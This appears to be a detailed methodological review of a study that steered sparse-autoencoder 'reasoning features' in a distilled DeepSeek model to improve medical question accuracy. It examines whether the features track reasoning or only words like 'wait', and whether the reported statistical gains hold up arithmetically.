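The features also correspond poorly to the errors of R1, which is more closely related to the steered model than o1 is. The two matches that Liu and colleagues call clear cover 15 of o1's 37 errors but only 4 of R1's 23, so R1 rarely made the mistakes that these features are supposed to prevent. It more often failed to integrate disease mechanisms, which accounted for 7 of its errors. The questions were ones that o1 had failed, so R1's errors on other questions could look different.

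The study does not classify the roughly 550 MedQA questions that the 8-billion-parameter model missed without steering. Many of those errors may come from a lack of knowledge that o1 would have had. A model that never learned which drug treats a particular fungal infection can't work out the answer by weighing the clues more carefully.

None of the five groups is named for premature closure (settling on an answer before considering the alternatives) either. R1 and o3-mini each made this mistake three times. This is the error one would most expect these features to counter, because ReasonScore is used to find features active around words of doubt and second thoughts.

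### The argument from the gains to reasoning

The accuracy results support the reasoning explanation more directly than the labels do. There is a good argument for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the gains probably come from "specific, high-value reasoning pathways".

ReasonScore selects features using general reasoning vocabulary, without medical answers, so it has no particular tendency to pick features for kidney disease or antibiotics. If features chosen this way raise medical accuracy, a plausible explanation is that they carry something general about reasoning that medical questions also require. The later ranking by accuracy does use medical answers, which weakens this argument for any feature chosen by that ranking.

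The study compared accuracy with and without steering on the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. Accuracy was higher with steering on all three question sets and at both strengths. The SAE was trained on reasoning traces for MedQA's training questions but none for the other two sets, so familiarity with MedQA is an unlikely explanation for the gain on PubMedQA. PubMedQA also provides the relevant findings in the prompt, so a better score there suggests that the model made better use of information it already had, as one would expect from better reasoning.

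At strength 2, the sizes of the gains fit this account, since the smallest gain was on MedMCQA, whose short questions require the least reasoning. But at strength 4, the gains on MedMCQA and MedQA were almost the same, so this pattern may be only weak evidence for the account.

Liu and colleagues also point out that raising the steering strength from 2 to 4 made the model's reasoning traces much longer but slightly lowered accuracy on MedQA and PubMedQA and barely raised it on MedMCQA. Within each condition, longer traces were no more likely to end in a correct answer. If writing more were enough to improve the answers, accuracy should have kept rising, so they attribute the benefit to the features themselves.

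This is a reasonable argument against the idea that more text always means better answers. It is weaker support for the claim that the features carry reasoning, because almost any steering vector that helps a little at moderate strength could do damage at a higher one, whatever its direction represents.

### Support from other studies

The medical gains are harder to dismiss because Galichin and colleagues had already improved the same model's accuracy on mathematics and science problems by steering it. In those tests, they took the majority answer from four responses. Of the seven features they list individually, six raised accuracy on all three tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where one feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%. That is four more correct answers, since the competition has only 30 problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science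 questions, the best features raised accuracy from 50% to 54%.

They had picked most of these features for doing well on MATH-500, their mathematics set, so the improvement on that set partly reflects the selection. They didn't use AIME or GPQA to choose features, which makes the gains on those two tests more informative.

Galichin and colleagues also investigated where the features come from. They trained an SAE on an ordinary Llama model processing general text, and none of their 46 verified features had a close match in it. They then continued the SAE's training after changing either the text or the model. 4% of the features appeared when they changed only the text to reasoning traces, and none appeared when they changed only the model to the reasoning model. After both changes, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which change came first.

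This supports the reasoning account because a feature that responded only to the style of the text should have been easier to find in the ordinary model when it read the same traces. But Galichin and colleagues counted two features as a match only when their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had shifted during training.

Evidence also comes from steering particular ways of reasoning. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder‑Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to control which strategy a model follows. They report that this could move models from a wrong reasoning path to a right one, and that it raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

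Results from steering on medical questions are mixed. In an independent study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) found signs of failure in a model's activations on medical questions but couldn't correct the failures by adding fixed directions. Ma and colleagues also point out that a gain from steering can't establish what a feature represents, since boosting a feature for a word like "wait" could change how the model writes even if the feature carries no reasoning.

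### The limits that Liu and colleagues state

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't steer random features unrelated to reasoning, and they recommend that future work do so. The lack of this control is the most serious gap in the case that reasoning features caused the gains. Their baseline is the unsteered model, so the 37 extra correct answers on MedQA show the combined effect of steering the model and of steering it in these particular directions. They also leave for future work a comparison with prompts that ask the model to reason for longer.

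They trained the SAE on a single layer and acknowledge that its features may still mix several concepts or combine reasoning with factual knowledge. For example, a feature they labelled protocol alignment might partly represent the content of common protocols. Even in the earlier work, it is uncertain how completely an SAE can capture this layer. Galichin and colleagues report 84.2% explained variance in the conference version of their paper and 68.5% in another version.

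The steering results come from one small distilled model. Liu and colleagues note that distilled models can develop internal representations that differ from their teachers', so they describe the match between o1's errors and this model's features as suggestive. They don't expect the features to transfer directly to closed models such as o1. A similar gain would also be hard to achieve with o1, which missed 5% of the questions, compared with 43% for the distilled model. To gain 37 questions, o1 would have to correct more than half of its errors.

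The error types are based on 37 wrong answers, so they can't show cases in which bad reasoning happened to reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues call these "silent failures". Steering could make them more or less common without changing accuracy.

Liu and colleagues state that they haven't shown that steering a group of features corrects the errors it seems to match. Showing this would take experiments on single features or groups, with a larger collection of classified errors from the same model. For example, physicians could classify the roughly 550 questions that the small model misses on MedQA, and the researchers could then steer only the protocol features and see which errors disappear. If the labels are right, this should reduce protocol errors more than errors about disease mechanisms, and steering the mechanism features should do the reverse. If both kinds of steering reduced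 all types of error equally, the labels would not help explain the gain, even if accuracy rose by the same three points.

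## The objection that the features track the words of reasoning

The features in the medical study have labels like cue weighting and protocol alignment, but Liu and colleagues first shortlisted them because they fire near words such as "wait" and "maybe". Ma and colleagues argue that many supposed reasoning features respond to the typical wording of reasoning text rather than the reasoning itself. If that is true of the medical features, they track a style of writing despite their labels, and steering may have raised accuracy by changing how the model writes.

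### How ReasonScore works

ReasonScore starts from a list of ten words. Galichin and colleagues compared formal step-by-step solutions with R1's reasoning traces for the same problems in OpenThoughts-114k. They sorted words by how much more often they occur in the traces, removed those that are very common in books (except "but"), and chose ten from the rest: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They counted "but" and "another" only when capitalized, because the lowercase forms mostly appear where the model isn't changing course.

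The score compares a feature's activity in a window around each of these words, from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it, with its activity elsewhere. Galichin and colleagues reasoned that a feature involved in a change of course should be active just before the word and stay active afterwards. They divide the feature's average activation inside the windows by the sum of all features' averages there to get its share of the activity near the words. They calculate its share outside the windows in the same way.

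The difference between the two shares would also favor a feature that fires only at "wait". To make such features rank lower, Galichin and colleagues multiply the first share by an entropy penalty:

ReasonScore_i = (share near the words) · H_i^α − (share elsewhere)

H_i = −(1 / log n) Σ p_i(r) log p_i(r)

In this formula, n is the number of words on the list, and p_i(r) is the fraction of the feature's activity near the listed words that occurs around word r. H_i is 1 if the feature is equally active around every word and 0 if it is active around only one. The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how severe the penalty is.

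Suppose the list had only three words, all equally frequent, and the averages of all features added up to 100 both near the words and elsewhere. The table compares two features with the same overall activity. Their shares are far larger than they would be in a real dictionary, to keep the numbers readable.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation around "wait" | 2.0 | 5.4 |
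| Average activation around "maybe" | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Average activation around "however" | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Share near the words | 2% | 2% |
| Share elsewhere | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Entropy H | 1 | 0.36 |
| H^0.7 | 1 | 0.49 |
| ReasonScore | 0.018 | 0.0078 |

Without the penalty, both features would score 0.018. Feature B loses more than half of that because 90% of its activity near the words is around "wait". Its score is still positive, so a feature that responds almost entirely to one word can rank high if it responds strongly enough.

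Galichin and colleagues calculated the score on 10 million tokens of OpenThoughts-114k, a reasoning dataset, and kept the top 0.3% of features, about 200. The tokens inside and outside the windows all come from this dataset, so the score doesn't measure whether a feature responds differently to "wait" in a proof and "wait" in everyday conversation. A feature that responds to hesitant words in any kind of text could get the same score as one that represents a change of mind.

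### Evidence that the features are more than word detectors

Because the score can't make this distinction, Galichin and colleagues inspected all 200 features by hand. They accepted a feature if the relevant concept was reliably present when it fired, it fired in a variety of reasoning tasks, and its effect on next-token scores made sense for reasoning. They accepted 46 and sorted them into uncertainty, exploration and reflection. The other 154 had activation patterns too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

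Some of the passages suggest that the features respond to more than the ten words. One of the uncertainty features fires on "This is a bit ambiguous", which contains none of them. Some reflection features fire where the model goes back to what the problem states. However, these passages all came from OpenThoughts, so the reviewers couldn't see whether the same features would fire on other kinds of text, such as a restaurant review by an undecided writer.

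They also steered each of the 46 features at strengths from −4 to 4 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe how the text changed. All but five fell into groups such as self-correction, numerical checking or comparing several methods. This gives evidence of how the features affect the text, which the passages alone can't provide. But a feature that only made the model write "wait" more often might also look like self-correction, since the model tends to recheck its work after writing that word.

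Their strongest evidence that the features reflect reasoning comes from comparing training stages. Hardly any of the 46 accepted features appeared until the SAE was trained with both the reasoning model and reasoning traces. The table also gives the results for all 200 candidates.

| What the SAE learned from | Top 200 features present | 46 accepted features present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, general text | 6% | 0% |
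| Ordinary model, then reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| General text, then reasoning model | 9% | 0% |
| Both changes, traces first | 78% | 60% |
| Both changes, model first | 73% | 51% |

Few of the 46 features appeared when the ordinary model read the traces, so they probably aren't simple word detectors. But the reasoning model also writes words like "wait" itself, and fine-tuning may have created new internal states that lead up to them. A feature could therefore be new in the reasoning model and still mostly track a word.

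Of the 200 features, 78% were present after both changes. Only 60% of the 46 that passed the manual review were, which implies about 83% of the 154 that failed. Emerging with reasoning training therefore doesn't show that a feature has a clear role in reasoning.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning partly gave new uses to directions that Llama already had. Ward and colleagues studied backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach and tries another, in the same 8-billion-parameter model. They ran the ordinary Llama model on reasoning traces, averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before the trace changed course, and subtracted its overall average. Adding the resulting vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the ordinary model didn't. The same calculation on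 the reasoning model gave a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 to the first, just above the 0.7 cutoff that Galichin and colleagues used for a match. These vectors are averages, not SAE features, so the two studies can both be right.

### Why sparsity could favor the cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up words. A word such as "wait" looks much the same every time, while the reasoning around it might concern a rash in one trace and an integral in the next. They write the activation as:

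h = a · v₁ + b · g

The direction v₁ represents the cue, which is the same in every trace. The vector g represents the varied content, which they model as random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. They assume an ideal dictionary with a feature for every one of these directions, so any loss must come from the sparsity penalty rather than missing features.

With a penalty of λ, the best sparse code moves each entry toward zero by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue's entry becomes a − λ/2. The content has a typical size of b/√(k − 1) in each direction, which shrinks as the number of directions grows, so eventually almost all of the content falls below the threshold.

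For example, if a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75, however many directions the content covers. If the content covers 4 directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, and about 42% of its energy (its squared length) remains on average. With 100 directions, the typical size is 0.1, and only about 0.2% remains. Ma and colleagues prove that the remaining energy has an upper limit that falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They prove a related limit for SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features instead of using a penalty.

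This explains how an SAE could find the cue and lose the rest, but the result depends on treating the content as random in every direction. If the model entered a similar internal state whenever it rechecked its work, that state would also be a stable direction, and the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue. The proof doesn't establish whether models have such a state. Ma and colleagues present the proof as a simplified motivation for their experiments.

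### Inserting trigger tokens into ordinary text

For their experiments, Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that meets three conditions. It must fire reliably on reasoning text and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must also keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

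The researchers looked for candidate features that were more active on reasoning text than on ordinary web text. The reasoning text came from s1K, a set of difficult mathematics problems with full reasoning traces, and General Inquiry, a broader set of questions and reasoned answers. They cut all texts to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each excerpt. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between a feature's average on reasoning text and its average on web text, divided by the pooled standard deviation, and took the top 100.

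For each candidate feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted three of them into excerpts of web text, either at the start, scattered throughout or in place of other words. They also tried inserting pairs and triples of tokens, and tokens with the context that usually precedes them. They compared the feature's activations on 500 altered and 500 unaltered excerpts and classified it by the insertion method that had the largest effect.

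In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and text collection, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Two additional runs on older Gemma models gave 43%, and two other ways of ranking features gave 95% and 96%.

One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 19, with the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained. This setup is the closest to that of the medical study, which steered the same model at the same layer but used a different SAE.

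| Effect of inserted tokens | Features, s1K | Features, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 46 | 25 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12 | 14 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 19 | 20 |
| Little or none | 23 | 41 |

On this model, 77 of the 100 candidates were sensitive to tokens on s1K and 59 on General Inquiry. Those totals include features whose average activation rose by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation when the tokens were inserted. A feature that responds this weakly may depend mainly on something else. The explanation that features track words is most convincing for those with large effects, which made up just under half of the candidates on s1K and a quarter on General Inquiry.

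In another model, Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, inserting a few tokens raised the mean activation of the candidate features from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But a few very active features can dominate a mean. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

It's also debatable whether a response to inserted words should disqualify a feature. A person who sees "Wait" at the start of a news report might briefly expect the writer to correct something. A feature that represented reconsidering could react the same way, because the word is evidence that someone is reconsidering. Under the second condition, that reaction would count against the feature.

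### The search for counterexamples

For each combination of model, layer and text collection, Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 features that had shown little or no response to inserted tokens and looked for counterexamples. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the passages that activated each feature and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit the guess and reworded the original reasoning to avoid the pattern. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A reworded passage counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

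None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as genuine. (An appendix gives the number as 153 without explaining the difference.) Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it did so for 33 of 40 features, so that model accounts for 7 of the 12 less certain verdicts but only about a sixth of the features. It was also the only model in the main experiments whose developers had trained it on long reasoning traces, so the evidence is a little weaker for the kind of model most relevant to the medical study.

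The published examples come from a smaller Gemma model. Feature 13118 in that model fires on a passage that splits 63 × 400 into smaller steps. It also fires on instructions for wrapping china plates separately and ironing shirts one part at a time. Gemini described it as detecting language about handling things individually. Another feature fires on a first-person plan for solving a subtraction problem and on an account of stocking a break room with coffee.

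These examples are good evidence against labels like "mathematical reasoning", but less clear evidence about reasoning in general. Working out how to pack china involves planning steps in order, which many people would call a simple kind of reasoning. Some of the reworded passages also lost content along with their style. One that was meant to preserve the multiplication reasoning only describes how tricks such as powers of ten make large calculations faster. It doesn't carry out a calculation, so a feature that tracked the steps of one could be expected not to activate.

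### Steering the contrastive features

Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, using the three features that best separated s1K from web text. They applied the formula from Galichin and colleagues with a strength of 2, so they added twice each feature's maximum activation.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
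| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these results "minimal changes", which fits feature 578 but understates the effects of the others. With feature 1053 steered, the model lost almost two thirds of its correct answers on GPQA. On AIME, accuracy dropped to 10.0%, which is three correct answers instead of eight. Two of the three features brought GPQA accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

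The test offers little support for either side. It shows that steering these features can do serious damage, but it covers only three features at one strength, which may have been too high for this model. Galichin and colleagues first searched for a suitable strength on the DeepSeek model, then found gains in mathematics and science at the same strength of 2. Ma and colleagues don't base their objection on these results, because they don't consider steering scores reliable evidence of what a feature encodes.

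### How much of the objection carries over to the medical features

Ma and colleagues didn't test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues accepted, or any feature from the medical study's SAE. Their candidate features only had to be more active on reasoning text than on web text, while the medical study selected features with ReasonScore and then a manual review. We therefore can't assume that 77% or 59% of the medical features would respond to inserted words.

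But ReasonScore is unlikely to do much better. It selects features for being active around ten particular words, so it relies on vocabulary even more directly than a general contrast does. The entropy penalty lowers the rank of features tied to one word, but not of features that respond to hesitant words in general. The manual review could have removed some of these, but reviewers who mostly see reasoning text have few chances to notice a feature firing on anything else.

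The standard for a genuine feature is also very strict. Gemini needed only three counterexamples of each kind, and it could look at the feature's activations while searching for them. This shows that a feature can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. Troponin tests for heart attacks would fail a similar standard because other conditions also raise troponin, but doctors still find them useful. However, a doctor who confuses high troponin with a heart attack is making a mistake, and Ma and colleagues think researchers make a similar one when they name features.

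They acknowledge two further limits. A feature that fails these tests could still respond partly to the reasoning and partly to a cue. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone. That would explain their results even if the model does represent reasoning internally. It would still be a problem for the medical study, because labels such as "mechanistic grounding" describe the function of individual features.

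### What activates a feature and what it causes

The insertion test and the search for counterexamples measure what makes a feature fire, while steering measures what happens when a researcher strengthens it. A fire alarm that burnt toast can set off still empties the building when it rings. Similarly, a feature that fires at the word "wait" might still make the model check its work when strengthened.

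In the same 8-billion-parameter model, adding the vector from Ward and colleagues at layer 10 reliably caused backtracking, but the vector was a poor detector of backtracking. It was present in many kinds of text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The vector also didn't directly raise the output scores of "wait" or "but", so its effect wasn't simply to promote those words. Someone who judged the vector by the passages where it was active would probably have missed its effect.

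A feature can also fire in the right places but have little useful effect. Fang and colleagues used ReasonScore to pick 143 features in the last layer of this model and tested whether steering each one could produce a particular reasoning strategy. Steering worked for 33% of them, compared with 61% of an equal number of features chosen for raising the output scores of words linked to a strategy. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) similarly reports that, in Gemma 2 models, features whose favored words appeared in the text when steered were much more effective than features whose favored words matched the passages that activated them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics was not the best way to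 find effective ones.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether steering does more than promote words. They compared it with directly raising the output scores of words linked to a strategy, and had three language models judge whether the new text showed the strategy more clearly than the unsteered text. On AIME problems, steering the DeepSeek model toward verifying an answer in another way succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 27% for raising the words' scores. In one example, the model with raised word scores wrote "another" but kept trying new values in the same formula, while the steered model looked for a different approach. Steering's advantage was smaller for exploring hypotheses, at 41% against 32%. These features were the best of those selected for their effects, so the results don't show what a typical ReasonScore feature does.

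A feature can also have effects that its activity wouldn't suggest. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) suppressed three of the most active features in the reasoning traces of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Suppressing one of them made the text longer and more repetitive, with more, not fewer, phrases about the model's own thinking. The interventions also damaged the formatting of formulas and final answers. Naming these features after the thinking they accompany would therefore miss their role in keeping the output orderly.

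The words a model writes can also affect its accuracy. Galichin and colleagues prevented the model from writing any of the ten reasoning words and compared this with banning ten words drawn at random from its traces. Accuracy on AIME was 20.0% with the reasoning words banned and 48.6% with random words banned. On GPQA it was 41.9% against 48.5%, and on MATH-500 86.6% against 89.4%. A feature that only made the model write "wait" or "alternatively" at the right moment could therefore improve its answers, because the model has learned to follow such words with a check or a new attempt.

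The objection weakens the medical study's feature labels more than its reported accuracy gains. Liu and colleagues named their features by reading the passages that activate them and looking at the next tokens they promote. Ma and colleagues found the first kind of evidence unreliable, and the second shows only a feature's immediate effect on the next token. If the protocol feature activated on any text containing "the next step is", the accuracy figures would stay the same, but we would have much less reason to think that steering had made the model follow clinical guidelines.

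Researchers could test the labels by checking both what activates a feature and what it causes. For the protocol feature, they could test activation by inserting guideline phrases into a hospital's parking instructions and rewording real treatment decisions so that they no longer sound like guidelines. They could test its effects through a blinded comparison of steered and unsteered traces by physicians, and by counting how often the model carries out the recommended steps in the right order. A feature that failed the first test but passed the second would deserve a label based on its effect, even if a few stock phrases could activate it.

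## Whether the accuracy gain is larger than chance

If Liu and colleagues had run the unsteered model on MedQA twice, the two scores would probably have differed a little. The gain of 37 questions is evidence for steering only if it is larger than such chance differences usually are. That depends on how many answers changed in either direction, which they don't report.

### Counting the flips

Both conditions use the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. Only the flips, the questions the model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other, are evidence of which condition is better. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) gives an example with two chatbot memory systems. The systems had the same result on 1,473 of 1,985 questions, so "the 512 disagreements are the entire evidence".

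Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the two directions of flip. Let b be the number of answers that steering fixed and c the number it broke. If steering made no difference to accuracy, each flip would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. The difference b − c would then have a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing the difference by this and squaring the result gives McNemar's statistic:

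χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

For a net gain of 37, the numerator is 37², or 1,369. With 126 flips, roughly 82 fixed and 45 broken, the statistic is about 10.9, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand comparisons. With 382 flips, or 30% of the test, the statistic is about 3.6, which falls short of the usual threshold. Accuracy would rise from 0.568 to 0.597 in both cases.

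Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does, to correct for flips coming in whole numbers. This lowers the two values to about 10.3 and 3.4, so the correction affects them much less than the number of flips does.

### Why a small push changes so many answers

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, but even a tiny disturbance can change its answers. The two leading tokens are often nearly tied, so the disturbance can swap them, and every later token then builds on a different text. A typical MedQA trace has about 1,700 tokens, so this has many chances to happen.

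Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that rounding errors alone can change which word a model prefers. A graphics processor adds up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on how many questions it handles at once. It rounds as it goes, so a different order can give a slightly different total. In one of their examples, the model preferred "know" to "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one setup, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

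Yuan and colleagues ran several models at temperature 0 on twelve setups that differed only in the type and number of processors and the batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter model related to the one in the medical study, more than 90% of the answers to MATH-500 problems diverged at some point when the model ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

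Different wording often leads to a different answer, though not always. Yuan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model in the medical study. Across the twelve setups, the standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was 1.59 points on MATH-500 and 4.60 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Steering changes the activations far more than rounding does, so it would probably change most traces even if the feature had nothing to do with reasoning.

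Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for o1 and the other models in their error analysis, but they don't give the temperature of the steered runs. A higher temperature would make token choice more random and probably cause more flips, though a temperature of 0 wouldn't remove them all. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models that rated other models' answers had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1.

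Small models are especially inconsistent. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models of 2 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MedQA and a general knowledge test, ten times each. At low temperatures, the models typically gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 50% to 80% of the questions.

The models' overall scores hardly changed between runs, because answers that went from right to wrong were mostly offset by answers that went from wrong to right. On the general knowledge test at a temperature of 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was consistent on 62% of the questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over the ten runs. If it was right about half the time on each of the other 38%, any two runs would differ in correctness on about 19% of the questions. These models had to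 give the answer letter first, so a model that writes a long trace before answering could well change its answers more often.

Two other estimates for MedQA are a little higher, and both imply flips on about 25% of the questions. The first uses a rule of thumb from Wang (2025). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models on a question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, here 0.568. The second rescales the 1.59 points from MATH-500 from 500 questions to 1,273, which gives 1.0 point per run and 1.4 points for the difference between two runs. This second estimate assumes that the model is as unstable on medical questions as on mathematics.

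The table shows, by arithmetic, how a net gain of 37 questions in a single run would look at these flip rates.

| Share of MedQA questions that flip | Flips | McNemar's statistic | P before correction | Smallest gain with P below .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 126 | 10.9 | .001 | 1.7 points |
| 19% | 242 | 5.7 | .017 | 2.4 points |
| 25% | 312 | 4.4 | .036 | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 382 | 3.6 | .058 | 3.0 points |

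A gain of 2.9 points is therefore close to the limit of what one run of MedQA can detect, unless the model is unusually consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) similarly warns that a 3-point rise in a single run of an AI agent could be due to randomness alone.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for how many questions a test needs to detect a given gain four times out of five. Detecting a gain of 2.9 points takes about 930 questions at a 10% flip rate and about 2,800 at 30%. MedQA's 1,273 questions would be enough at the 10% rate but less than half the number needed at 30%.

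### The published tests

Liu and colleagues report a McNemar statistic of 10.9 for MedQA (P = .002), 18.6 for PubMedQA (P < .001) and 3.9 for MedMCQA (P = .15). They don't say which strengths each statistic compares.

The P values include a correction for multiple comparisons. The three conditions (no steering, strength 2 and strength 4) give three pairs to compare on each question set. If steering did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one of the three uncorrected P values would fall below .05 about 14% of the time. Holm's method sorts the P values, multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest as it is. If an adjusted value is then lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

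The MedMCQA result is significant only without the correction. A statistic of 3.9 has an uncorrected P value of about .048, just under the threshold. The correction multiplies this by three, giving about .145, which agrees with the published .15 given the rounding in the 3.9. This might explain why Liu and colleagues claimed significant gains on all three sets in their preprint's abstract but on only two in the final paper. The preprint's abstract doesn't give P values, so this is a guess, and they may have changed other parts of the analysis between December 2025 and May 2026.

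Results this close to the significance threshold also depend on the version of the statistical test. Kotawala describes two models whose scores on 10,042 questions differ by 0.46 points. The P value is .049 with the usual approximation and .054 with an exact calculation. MedMCQA's uncorrected result would have been similarly sensitive to this choice, so the final paper's more cautious wording suits it better.

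On MedQA, the uncorrected P value for the statistic of 10.9 is just under .001. Multiplying it by two gives the published .002, while multiplying it by three would give .003. If Liu and colleagues corrected each question set separately, this suggests that another MedQA comparison had a smaller P value. The 10.9 might then belong to strength 4, where the net gain was only 27 questions. In a single run, that would require 67 flips, or about 5% of the test.

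### Checking the numbers against a single run

We can check arithmetically whether these statistics could come from one run per condition. By McNemar's formula, the number of flips is the net gain squared, divided by the statistic. The table gives this number for each set, assuming that the statistic compares strength 2 with no steering and that the study used the standard tests.

| Question set | Questions | Net gain at strength 2 | Published statistic | Flips needed (arithmetic) |
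|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 37 | 10.9 | 126, or 10% |
| MedMCQA | 6,150 | about 105 | 3.9 | about 2,800, or 46% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 15 or 16 | 18.6 | 12 to 14 |

The PubMedQA result is impossible because a net gain of 15 questions needs at least 15 flips, so the statistic could not exceed 16 even if steering broke no answers. The accuracy of 0.739 also doesn't fit a single run of 500 questions, since 369 correct answers give 0.738 and 370 give 0.740. Using all 1,000 expert-labelled questions would make both the statistic and the accuracy possible, but with only about 52 flips.

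The 46% flip rate on MedMCQA is suspicious for the opposite reason. At this accuracy, two unrelated sets of answers would flip on about 50% of the questions. It would be odd for the same kind of steering to scramble nearly all of the model's MedMCQA answers but leave 90% of its MedQA results unchanged.

The confidence intervals raise the same doubt. For one run, the usual 95% interval around an accuracy p on n questions extends this far on each side:

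1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For MedQA without steering, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.568 · 0.432 / 1,273), or about 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues give an interval of 0.565 to 0.570, which extends only about 0.25 points on either side.

| Condition | Published interval | One run on the standard test (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, no steering | ±0.25 points | ±2.7 points |
| MedQA, strength 2 | ±1.3 | ±2.7 |
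| MedMCQA, no steering | ±0.2 | ±1.2 |
| MedMCQA, strength 2 | ±1.4 | ±1.2 |
| PubMedQA, no steering | ±0.4 | ±4.0 |
| PubMedQA, strength 2 | ±1.7 | ±3.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe the intervals as "computed from question-level paired data". Pairing can narrow the interval around the difference in accuracy between two conditions, but not the interval around either condition's accuracy. Pairing also can't explain why the MedQA interval is five times as wide with steering as without it, even though the questions are the same and the accuracies are similar.

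More answers per question could explain why the intervals, except the one for steered MedMCQA, are narrower than a single run of the full test would give. If every answer were treated as independent, an interval of ±1.3 points would correspond to about four answers per MedQA question, and ±0.25 to about a hundred. The second figure is rough because the published limits have only three decimals.

A test on the length of the reasoning traces supports the same conclusion. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences in length between paired traces by size, then adds up the ranks of those that go in one direction to get a sum, W. With 1,273 pairs, the ranks run from 1 to 1,273, so W can't exceed 1,273 · 1,274 / 2, or 810,901. Liu and colleagues report a W of 6,010,329 for MedQA, which requires at least 3,467 pairs, or nearly three per question. Their W for PubMedQA, 257,830, is also above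 the maximum of 125,250 for 500 pairs.

Liu and colleagues therefore probably pooled several observations per question, at least on MedQA, but they don't explain this. The extra observations could be repeated runs, runs with different steered features, or something else. We can't tell which from the published numbers.

### Why repeated answers count for less

Pooling makes McNemar's statistic larger. Suppose a single run has a net gain of 37 from 382 flips, for a statistic of 3.6. Pooling three identical copies of that run would give a net gain of 111 from 1,146 flips. The statistic would be 111² / 1,146, or about 10.8, which is almost the published value, although the copies add no new information.

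Asking the model the same questions again adds some information, because the new answers aren't exact copies of the old ones. Wang separates two kinds of noise. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different tries, and averaging over more tries reduces it. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test. More tries can't reduce it, because if the test has unusually many questions that suit the steered model, every try includes those same questions.

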